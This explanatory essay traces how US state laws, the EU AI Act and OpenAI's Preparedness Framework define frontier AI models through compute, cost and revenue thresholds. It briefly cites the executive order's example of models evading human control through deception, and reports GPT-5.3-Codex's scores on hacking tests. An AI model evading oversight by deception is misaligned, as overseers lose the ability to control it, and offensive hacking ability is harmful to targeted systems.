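US lawmakers have rewritten their definition of a frontier AI model several times, mostly before any duties applied and in response to letters and testimony. The chip rules, by contrast, changed after Nvidia had designed products to fit them. California, New York and Illinois borrowed from earlier texts, so a reader can follow one definition from October 2023 to the summer of 2026 and see which models each edit added or removed.

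### A temporary number

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 contained two definitions of a "dual-use foundation model". The first was based on capabilities and covered large models, trained on broad data, that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

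The order required the Commerce Department to set technical conditions based on this description and keep them up to date. Until the department first set them, the reporting duties applied to any model above the order's compute thresholds, the main one being 10²⁶ operations. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, calls this compute-based definition a placeholder. State lawmakers kept using the 10²⁶ figure after the order was revoked.

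### From "or" to "and"

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of "covered models" to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The version that the state Senate passed in May covered a model that met either of two criteria:

- Its developer trained it with more than 10²⁶ operations.
- Its developer used enough computing power that the model could reasonably be expected to match one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in 2024, judged by common benchmarks of general performance.

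The final version dropped the second criterion. To be covered, a new model now had to exceed 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, at average cloud prices when training began. A separate provision covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data).

The May text joined its second criterion to the first with "or", which can only bring more models under a rule. This meant the rule could still cover equally capable models if better methods let developers build them with less computing. The final text used "and", which can only take models out, to avoid covering too many if falling prices let small companies afford 10²⁶ operations.

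Both changes were likely. As a rough illustration of their effect, suppose 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million in 2024. If better methods halve the computing needed every nine months, a developer could match that model three years later for about $6 million, even at 2024 computing prices. If instead the price of computing halves, a model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations would cost $75 million. The May text would have covered both of these cheaper models, but the final text would have covered neither.

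The new wording made no difference at first, because training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations still cost over $100 million. Once prices fell far enough, the cost threshold alone would have determined whether a model was covered, and each further fall in prices would have let developers use more computing without being covered.

Which text was better depends on what lawmakers wanted to regulate. If they were worried about a certain level of ability, a model that reaches it for $6 million is as dangerous as one that cost $100 million, and probably harder to track. If they wanted to regulate only the frontier, the May text would have become too broad, because it compared every later model with the standard of 2024 and by late 2026 would have covered many models well behind the best ones. A regulator with the power to raise the benchmark could have fixed this without removing the criterion.

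### Who asked for the change

In a letter of 8 May 2024, SIIA (2024), a software trade association, joined the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and other business groups in opposing the bill. They objected that it was "not entirely clear" which models would count as performing similarly. They also argued that a definition based on size was both too broad and too narrow, since a small model could be riskier than a large one. The first objection was fair, because a developer would have had to predict benchmark results before training. But the second is an argument for covering more small models, and deleting the performance criterion meant that the bill covered fewer of them.

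Wiener gave a different reason for reconsidering the definition. In Safe Secure AI's *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (20 May 2024), he wrote that he had met people from startups, universities and the open-source community, and was considering amendments. He said he had always meant to spare startups, but some people had raised good-faith concerns that the wording might burden them. He announced the $100 million condition at a town hall, according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is ‘not looking to cover startups’*. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* also reports that critics feared the performance criterion would cover smaller models over time.

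The new wording appeared in the bill on 5 June. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the change "The Big Flip" and said it severely weakened the bill. He blamed industry lobbyists and "hyperbolic false claims". Wiener had also complained of inaccurate and inflammatory posts, including claims that the bill threatened developers with prison for training or releasing a model.

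Some opponents also objected to the cost condition. The International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) argued that it is not always clear what a training run costs, and that the condition would give regulators a reason to investigate companies' finances. Its signatories also pointed out that falling prices could favour a competitor who trained a similar model six months later. The bill partly answered the first point by using market prices, so a developer's own discounts would not count. But the developer would still assess the cost, and only had to do so "reasonably".

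### Later edits and the veto

Not all of the amendments that followed narrowed the bill. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the June 2024 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, identified two drafting gaps. The bill exempted "derivative" models, which included unmodified copies, so a developer might have escaped most duties by copying its own model onto other hardware. The definition of "developer" excluded a "computing cluster", so it was unclear whether a company that trained a model on its own cluster counted as a developer. Committee members closed both gaps before the bill could become law.

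The committee also wanted a regulator to update the compute threshold from 2027, because staff could not tell whether it would prove too high or too low. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations might one day be dangerous, and one trained with 10²⁶ might prove harmless. But only the legislature could have changed the $100 million floor. If models cheaper than that became dangerous, the regulator could not have covered them by lowering the compute threshold.

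Companies kept objecting over the summer. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with many AI investments, called the $100 million floor "largely meaningless" because many startups had raised more than that to pay for training. This argument is weak because the floor applied to the computing cost of a single model, not to a company's total funding. The firm also complained, correctly, that fine-tuned models had no cost floor. The final text added one of $10 million alongside the existing threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, expected startups and universities to pass the compute threshold soon, and asked for a firm duty to update it in consultation with them.

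Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The criterion deleted in June would have met part of this objection by covering smaller models that matched large ones in general performance, but not those dangerous only in a narrow field such as biology. Newsom also thought the bill too broad because it applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks.

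### A test of the company

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener, which also starts from 10²⁶ operations. Its duties are much lighter, so covering a harmless model does less damage. California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) sets out three definitions:

- A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer.
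- A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, using or intending to use that much computing.
- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish a basic report on each new frontier model and tell the state about certain serious incidents. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

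The revenue test measures the company, whereas SB 1047's cost test measured the model. Revenue is easier to establish because companies already keep accounts, and because the test uses last year's figure, a developer knows its status when the year begins. Counting affiliates' revenue stops a large group from avoiding the heavier duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. But a company that has raised billions from investors and sold almost nothing can train a frontier model without counting as "large".

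In early July 2025, SB 53 defined a "large developer" by computing power alone. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed adding a revenue threshold of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups" (*SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). By September the threshold was $500 million. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists this among several changes made "to address opposition concerns", but does not identify who asked for it or explain why $100 million was too low. Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade group opposed it unless amended.

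Two less noticeable changes on the same list may matter more. Under the July text, a company that had trained one model above the threshold would also have had to consider its smaller general-purpose models and explain why it left any out of its safety protocol. The September text covered only models above 10²⁶ operations. The July text also let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation, subject to limits. The enacted law instead requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the legislature annually, starting by 1 January 2027. Legislators acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that they might then need to legislate again.

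### New York's edits in both directions

New York's RAISE Act began with a definition closer to SB 1047's. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million, as well as distilled models, which are smaller models trained on a larger one's outputs to gain similar abilities. According to JD Supra, a distilled model counted if its computing cost exceeded $5 million. A "large developer" was one that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. Universities doing academic research were exempt.

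Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislative leaders had agreed to amend it, as Loring (2026) explains in *New York's RAISE Act*. According to Maldonado in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, the amendments of March 2026 adopted California's wording, which removed the cost floor and distilled models. Removing distilled models narrowed the law, but removing the cost floor widened it, because a model above 10²⁶ operations now counts however cheap it was to train.

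The table applies the definitions to four hypothetical models.

| Model | SB 1047, May 2024 | SB 1047, final | RAISE Act as signed | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁶ operations, $150 million | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| 2 × 10²⁶ operations, $80 million after prices fall | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| 3 × 10²⁵ operations, $30 million, matches a 2024 frontier model through better methods | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
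| 3 × 10²⁵ operations, $30 million, distilled from a frontier model that it nearly matches | Covered if it performs as well as the 2024 standard | Not covered | Covered | Probably not covered |

The last entry is uncertain because California counts later training that a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". A distilled model is normally separate from the larger model it learns from, so the compute used to train the larger model probably doesn't count towards the distilled model's total. The results in the last column match those under the 2023 placeholder, which shows that little of the drafting in between survived.

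New York also replaced its test for large developers, $100 million in spending on computing, with California's test of $500 million in annual revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says this narrows the law, which is probably right, since a company could easily spend $100 million on computing before it earned $500 million in a year. But the amended law also gives some duties to frontier developers below the revenue threshold. They must publish a report before releasing a new frontier model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

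The amendments were mainly meant to bring New York's law closer to California's, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes. A shared definition spares developers from working out their status separately in each state. The goal of matching California also explains why some edits narrowed the law and others broadened it, which would be odd if the only aim had been to shrink it. But matching California is no reason to think distilled models are safe, and New York lost a provision aimed at a known weakness of compute thresholds.

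### Illinois and modified models

Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which uses California's thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. Large developers must also pay for an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in the country, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The revenue threshold therefore matters more in Illinois than in California.

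OpenAI and Anthropic both testified in support of the bill. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that Jeremy Kudon, director of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups, warned that small companies adapting larger models could "fall into that definition". He added that $500 million would come to seem a modest revenue as the industry grew. California's wording largely addresses the first concern, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations, and a startup that makes small changes to someone else's model has not done so.

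An earlier draft of the Illinois bill dealt directly with modified models. If an unaffiliated person made a modified version, the original developer was not responsible for it as "frontier developer", and the person who made it was a frontier developer if they met the definition for that version. Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 21 May, deleted both sentences without giving a reason. Schweikert reports that a state agency, the nonprofit Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans requested or recommended amendments that week, but doesn't say who wanted this one. The deletion may have removed a needless clarification or reopened the question of who is responsible for a modified model, and the public record doesn't show which the drafters intended.

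### Lobbying and evasion

Lobbying over scope is an attempt to change a duty before legislators impose it, and they can refuse. Evasion means escaping a duty that is already in force. Helping to narrow SB 1047 was not evasion, because it was still a bill. Its critics may have used false claims to win votes, which would be a good reason to distrust them but would not make their lobbying evasion.

The change from "or" to "and" still deserves scrutiny, because some of the models it removed were, by the bill's own test, as capable as those that remained. Wiener said he wanted to protect startups. He could have done so by adding the cost floor and keeping the performance criterion, so that a model had to cost over $100 million and meet either of the original tests. But this would have made little difference, because it would have added only models that cost more than $100 million and used fewer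 than 10²⁶ operations, and there would be none of those once prices fell far enough. Most of the narrowing came from the cost floor, which the aim of protecting startups explains. The legislature narrowed its own text under pressure, and the public letters contain objections to the old wording but no draft of the new one.

The reasons for SB 53's changes are less well documented. Raising the revenue threshold to $500 million did not help the largest developers, which earn far more. They did benefit when legislators removed their smaller models from the bill, and "opposition concerns" does little to explain why legislators did so. This removal is still not evidence of gaming, since the committee disclosed it before the final vote and legislators could have rejected it.

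### Proposals in Congress

A bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives, the Great American AI Act, would put California's definition into federal law, according to Maldonado. She would prefer Congress to have a federal centre develop and regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. Executive Order 14110 assigned a similar task to the Commerce Department.

Three stronger proposals were before Congress or in draft by early December 2026: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. The news site Transformer described them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require government approval before a developer released an advanced model,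 and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Developers would therefore have much more to gain from staying outside these bills' definitions than from staying outside those in the state laws. None of the bills would override stronger state laws, so the 10²⁶ threshold would probably stay in use even if one passed.

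## The European Union's compute threshold

Only California's legislature can change the state's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, and gives officials more ways to correct errors the threshold causes. For example, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can change the number without new legislation.

### A presumption and a power to designate

The Act places some duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model. A provider is the company or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Providers have further duties if their model poses "systemic risk", which the Act ties to "high-impact capabilities". These are capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models".

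That wording is a standard that a provider would struggle to apply before training a model. Article 51 therefore adds a numerical rule. If a provider uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total to train a model, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Providers of open-source models also lose some of their exemptions. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

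The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe how the Commission would apply these provisions. They came out on 18 July, about two weeks before the duties took effect. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a provider that prefers another reading has to be ready to defend it.

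The guidelines use a lower number, 10²³ FLOP, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. The model must also be able to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. This test is only indicative. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its provider used 10²⁴ FLOP, and a smaller model can qualify if it is unusually versatile. The Commission raised the number to 10²³ FLOP after a public consultation, because academic groups and non-profits had built several of the small models among its original examples purely for research.

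A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10²⁵ threshold or learning that it will. Providers reserve chips well before they start training, so the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the main run begins. In the notification, the provider must give its estimate to two significant figures and explain its method. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep tracking compute for as long as it develops the model.

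The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, and it must apply the criteria in an annex to the Act. The provider's extra duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision. If a model crosses the threshold and its provider does not notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model and fine the provider. The duties then date back to when the model qualified, so failing to notify does not delay them. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the official text of the provision, a provider can ask for reassessment of a below-threshold designation after six months, but only with "objective, detailed and new reasons".

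Designation is the Act's remedy for under-inclusion, and it had no equivalent in SB 1047's final text or SB 53. It is slower than applying a numerical threshold because someone has to notice the model, gather evidence about it and defend a decision that applies to that model alone.

### What counts as one model

Anyone who applies a compute threshold has to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. A company typically trains a large base model, then fine-tunes it, compresses it, merges it with others and releases several versions over a year or more. If every stage produced a new model, the compute total could restart at zero each time.

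The European Commission deals with this by interpreting "model" broadly. A model's development begins with the large pretraining run that builds its general abilities and includes anything the provider does to it afterwards, before or after release. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining and later spends 3 × 10²⁴ on reinforcement learning. Neither stage reaches the threshold, but the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, so the company must notify the Commission. Work that a contractor does on the provider's behalf also counts.

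This approach matches how companies now build models, with a growing share of computing done after pretraining. It also spares providers from treating every update as a new product with its own paperwork. But two versions released a year apart may differ greatly in ability and still count as one model. To address this, the Commission requires providers to assess systemic risk continuously, with fuller assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions.

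### What computing counts

As a general rule, the European Commission wants providers to count all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes the calculations that adjust the model during pretraining and fine-tuning, as well as two things that a narrower definition might have missed.

A provider that trains on synthetic data, meaning material generated by an AI model, must count the computing used to produce it unless the data is publicly accessible. This includes the computing for any samples the provider discarded. In the Commission's example, a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. The computing for all 100 counts, because the company could not have picked those ten without making the rest. A provider that merges the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) of several models, or starts from existing weights, must also add the computing that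 went into them. Merging a model that took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP with one that took 5 × 10²⁴ gives a total above the threshold.

The Commission also lists examples of computing that providers need not count, and says the list may change:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since it may be indistinguishable from other public data
- purely diagnostic work, such as evaluating a model or attacking it to find its weaknesses
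- research that improves a model only through what people learn from it, including failed experiments with synthetic data
- training the parent models used in distillation
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning
- repeating calculations to save memory.

Most of these exclusions are easy to justify. Counting evaluation compute, for example, would push a carefully tested model closer to the threshold than a carelessly tested one. The exclusion for distillation is harder to reconcile with the general rule, because a distilled model gets much of its ability from its parent model, and the Commission gives no reason for it. New York's original text explicitly covered distilled models. In the EU, a distilled model below the threshold with abilities close to the frontier would be an obvious candidate for designation.

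The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, while the US chip rules multiply operations by their bit length. A provider that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can often train faster on the same chips, but its total under the AI Act stays the same if it performs the same number of operations.

### Estimating the total

Providers may choose how to estimate their compute. The European Commission describes two common methods, one based on the model's design and the other on the hardware.

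For many large language models, the design-based method reduces to a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that the model processes in training. The factor of six arises because, for each token, a model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to calculate how each parameter should change. The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so their providers have to count the operations in each training step more directly.

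The hardware method starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they run, in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U is the average share of that peak the chips achieve. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider calculates each period separately and adds the results.

The Commission worked through eight unnamed models, most with one to four billion parameters, to show the methods and justify its 10²³ figure. It rounded some of the results down.

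| Model | What the Commission knew | Estimate in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8 billion parameters, 3.3 trillion tokens | 7.5 × 10²² |
| B (images) | 200,000 hours on A100 chips | 10²³ |
| C | 600 million parameters, 36 trillion tokens | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| D | 1.54 billion parameters, 18 trillion tokens | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| E | 1.7 billion parameters, 36 trillion tokens | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| F | 2.5 billion parameters, 12 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10²³ |
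| G | 2.6 billion parameters, 61 billion tokens repeated 164 times | 1.5 × 10²³ |
| H | 370,000 hours on H100 chips | 6.5 × 10²³ |

For model A, the calculation is 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion. For model B, the Commission converted 200,000 chip-hours into 720 million chip-seconds and assumed that the chips achieved half of a peak of 300 trillion FLOP per second. Model A has more than six times as many parameters as model C but took less compute to train, because model C was trained on eleven times as much text. Repeated data counts every time the model processes it, as with model G.

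By the same formulas, a dense model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10²⁵ FLOP after training on about 16.7 trillion tokens, and 10,000 H100 chips would perform that much computation in a little over 23 days at the Commission's assumed efficiency.

An estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's best judgement. The Commission allows this margin because a provider may have to make the estimate before training ends, when it can't know exactly how efficiently its chips will run. If a provider estimates 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵. For any estimate between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.43 × 10²⁵, the true figure could be on either side of the threshold.

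Two honest teams could therefore estimate the same training run and disagree about whether to notify. The guidelines address this by requiring providers to keep tracking their compute. A provider that estimates 9 × 10²⁴ need not notify at the outset, but it must compare the estimate with the computing its chips actually perform, and it has two weeks to notify once it learns that the total has crossed or will cross the threshold. It must also record its assumptions, which an investigator can check later. The 30% margin is small compared with the other errors in the proxy. If better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, they match a 30% increase in less than four months.

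### When somebody else changes the model

The broad reading of "model" applies only to the original provider and those working for it. When an unconnected company modifies a model, the European Commission asks whether the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. If it does, that company becomes the provider of the modified model. The Commission's indicative threshold for such a change is more than a third as much compute as the original training used.

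The Commission chose a fraction instead of a fixed number so that the rule would treat large and small models alike. Under the formula for dense models, training a model with P parameters on D tokens takes 6 × P × D operations. A company that trains it further on d tokens uses 6 × P × d operations, so the parameters cancel out and the ratio is d ÷ D. For a model originally trained on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is five trillion more, whatever the model's size.

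A company modifying another company's model often doesn't know how much compute the original took. If it can't estimate the figure either, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a systemic-risk model. This can be much stricter than the normal rule. A company modifying a model that took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would normally become its provider only after using more than 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is twice the threshold for a systemic-risk model trained from scratch.

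A company that modifies an ordinary general-purpose model enough to cross the threshold only has to document its own changes and the data it used. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the law presumes that the modified one is too, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the full set of duties. The Commission accepts that few modifications are now large enough to cross the threshold, and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking".

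The rule protects small firms well, and the startups that worried about SB 1047 and the Illinois bill would have little to fear from it. But compute is a weaker proxy for the effect of a modification than for the ability of a new model, since a fairly small amount of fine-tuning can change how a model behaves. The Commission justifies the one-third line partly by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how modifications above that line will change the risk, which suggests that the provider should foresee and deal with the effects of smaller ones. The one-third figure is also only indicative, so the Commission could still treat a smaller modification as significant.

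### Contesting the classification

A provider can rebut the presumption, but it must submit its arguments with the notification and bears the burden of proof. The European Commission will assess whether the arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption, which is a high standard. It expects actual or forecast benchmark results, and strongly advises providers to add details such as the model's size, design and training data.

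A provider has most to gain from showing that its model is not among the most advanced. The Commission judges this against the frontier at the time of notification. A model trained with just over 10²⁵ FLOP was close to the frontier when lawmakers agreed on the threshold, but as the best models improve, providers should find it easier to keep new models trained with that much compute out of the category. The Commission will also consider how far a model exceeds the threshold, so a provider whose model used 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP has a better chance than one whose model used 10²⁶.

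Providers can also argue that a model with high-impact capabilities poses no systemic risk, but they can't rely on safeguards to prove it. The Commission says that a model with safeguards, whether in place or planned, still poses risks that its provider must keep assessing and reducing. The guidelines are right to do this, because if a promise of good safeguards took a model out of the systemic-risk category, the provider would no longer have a duty under the Act to test those safeguards or keep them working. Safeguards can also fail, and a provider may remove them after release. They still count towards the provider's duty to reduce risk.

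The duties apply while the Commission considers the arguments, so a provider can't delay them with a weak challenge. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end when it tells the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if its information turns out to be wrong, and the Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also designate the model later on other grounds.

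### The pressure to raise the threshold

*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has warned about catastrophic risks from AI, was among the experts who supported changing the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already lets providers contest a classification, so these experts presumably had a fuller procedure in mind.

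The case for raising the threshold follows from the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities as those of the most advanced models. The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold no longer singles out those models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) said that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months. If most of them are well behind the leaders, the presumption will usually be wrong, and the Commission will have to read a file on each model whose provider objects. It has few people to do this. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, had about 40 people in its AI safety unit.

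The case against raising the threshold is that, as algorithms improve, training with 10²⁵ FLOP produces a more capable model each year. A model that could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack is no less dangerous after a competitor releases a better one. On this view, the threshold should fall over time.

The Act's drafters did not clearly settle whether the threshold should rise or fall over time. They wrote in a recital, an explanatory passage reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, that it should change to reflect developments "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Better algorithms favour a lower number, while more efficient hardware lets more companies pass any given number, which favours a higher one. The definition of high-impact capabilities supports raising the threshold, but a higher threshold would no longer cover models that regulators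 would have considered dangerous two years earlier.

France and Germany have a commercial interest in the threshold, but they are lobbying over it, not gaming it. The cost to local firms is still a poor basis for setting the threshold, because it doesn't affect which models are dangerous. A government worried about that cost could ask for lighter duties instead.

The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, which lets it amend parts of a law itself. From September 2024 to June 2025, a pool of specialists advised the Commission on how to classify models, and one of their six reports dealt with compute thresholds, according to the Commission's research centre (JRC, 2025). The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025 and preferred to keep the matter separate from a wider simplification of EU digital law. The Parliament and the member states' governments amended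 the Act in May 2026 to deal with problems such as missing technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, as described in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note from February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but gave low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. These priorities would fit together poorly if the threshold rose, because the European Commission would then depend more on designation to reach dangerous models below it. By April, the Commission had not committed to a new threshold. In its published answers to providers, it says that it "must adjust this threshold when necessary", but it sets no date for an adjustment and no test for when one is necessary.

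### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models. The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents.

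As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the Commission has changed the 10²⁵ threshold. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists subjects from the Commission's summary of the 18 November meeting of the AI Board, which brings together the member states, and the threshold is not among them. There is also no confirmed case of the Commission designating a model under Article 52 or of a provider contesting a classification. Providers may have done so privately, since they submit their arguments confidentially. The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, but that act does not classify the models behind online services.

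The missing cases make it hard to judge how well the Act's corrections work. The power to designate models may deter a company from building one just below the threshold, but only if the company expects officials to use that power. The rebuttal procedure might exempt most of the models that the threshold wrongly captures, or it might be so demanding that their providers accept the duties instead.

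Enforcement also depends heavily on what providers report about themselves. In November 2026, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament, and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell complained in an open letter that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including compute figures. Companies that rent out chips could supply some evidence, because they know how many chips a customer used (N in the Commission's hardware formula) and for how long (L). The customer would still have to reveal how efficiently the chips ran and which jobs contributed to which model.

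## OpenAI's labels for its own models

The EU relies on AI companies to report facts about their models, such as training compute. Companies have even more control over their own safety frameworks, because they write the definitions, run the tests and decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and a second version in April 2025. Critics have objected to how the company used the labels "frontier model", which affected what OpenAI published about a model, and "High", which determines the safeguards a model needs.

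### "Not a frontier model"

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 with a system card, the safety report that usually accompanies a new model. In it, OpenAI (2025) wrote that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model", although it was the company's largest language model at the time. OpenAI explained that GPT-4.5 had no new frontier capabilities compared with the company's earlier reasoning models and did worse than several of them on most tests of dangerous capabilities.

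The updated system card in OpenAI's launch post left that line out, according to Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*. The article argues that GPT-4.5 was a frontier model because it was the largest model the public had been able to test. It also cites estimates that GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4. Outside estimates for GPT-4 are around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so GPT-4.5 probably exceeded the 10²⁶ threshold that California adopted later that year. A model can therefore be at the frontier in size but not in ability, and OpenAI was using "frontier" to refer to ability.

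The label had little effect on how OpenAI handled GPT-4.5. The company still tested the model for dangerous capabilities, published the results, and rated it medium risk overall. In April 2025, OpenAI promised in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* to keep publishing such findings "with each frontier model release" and listed GPT-4.5 as a past example, which contradicts the original label.

The label mattered more for GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released on 14 April 2025, the day before it made that promise. OpenAI published no system card, and a spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 didn't need a separate one because it was not a frontier model. Another report may add little if a model is less capable than ones the company has already assessed. But OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as much better at coding than GPT-4o, and without a report outsiders couldn't check how far that improvement extended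 to dangerous tasks. In May, OpenAI opened a website for safety results and included GPT-4.1's scores on harmful requests, attempts to bypass its safeguards and factual errors. These were not the dangerous-capability tests whose results OpenAI had published for GPT-4.5.

No law required a system card at the time, so OpenAI departed only from custom. The 2025 framework covers "every frontier model" that OpenAI plans to release but doesn't define the term, and OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. California's SB 53 has since removed some of this discretion by basing its reporting duty on a model's training compute rather than the company's label. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.1's training compute, so nobody outside the company can say whether the model would have qualified.

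### The first High rating in cybersecurity

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High could significantly increase an existing danger of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys such a model. A model that reaches Critical could create a new kind of threat and needs safeguards even during development.

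In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful security flaws. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it expected models to cross this threshold "in the near future".

OpenAI first applied the High label in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, to a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model was the first to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its main hacking tests:

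- On professional-level hacking puzzles, it matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.
- On a test of how consistently a model can find and exploit flaws in web applications, it scored 90%, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex.
- On simulated attacks against whole networks, it succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex.

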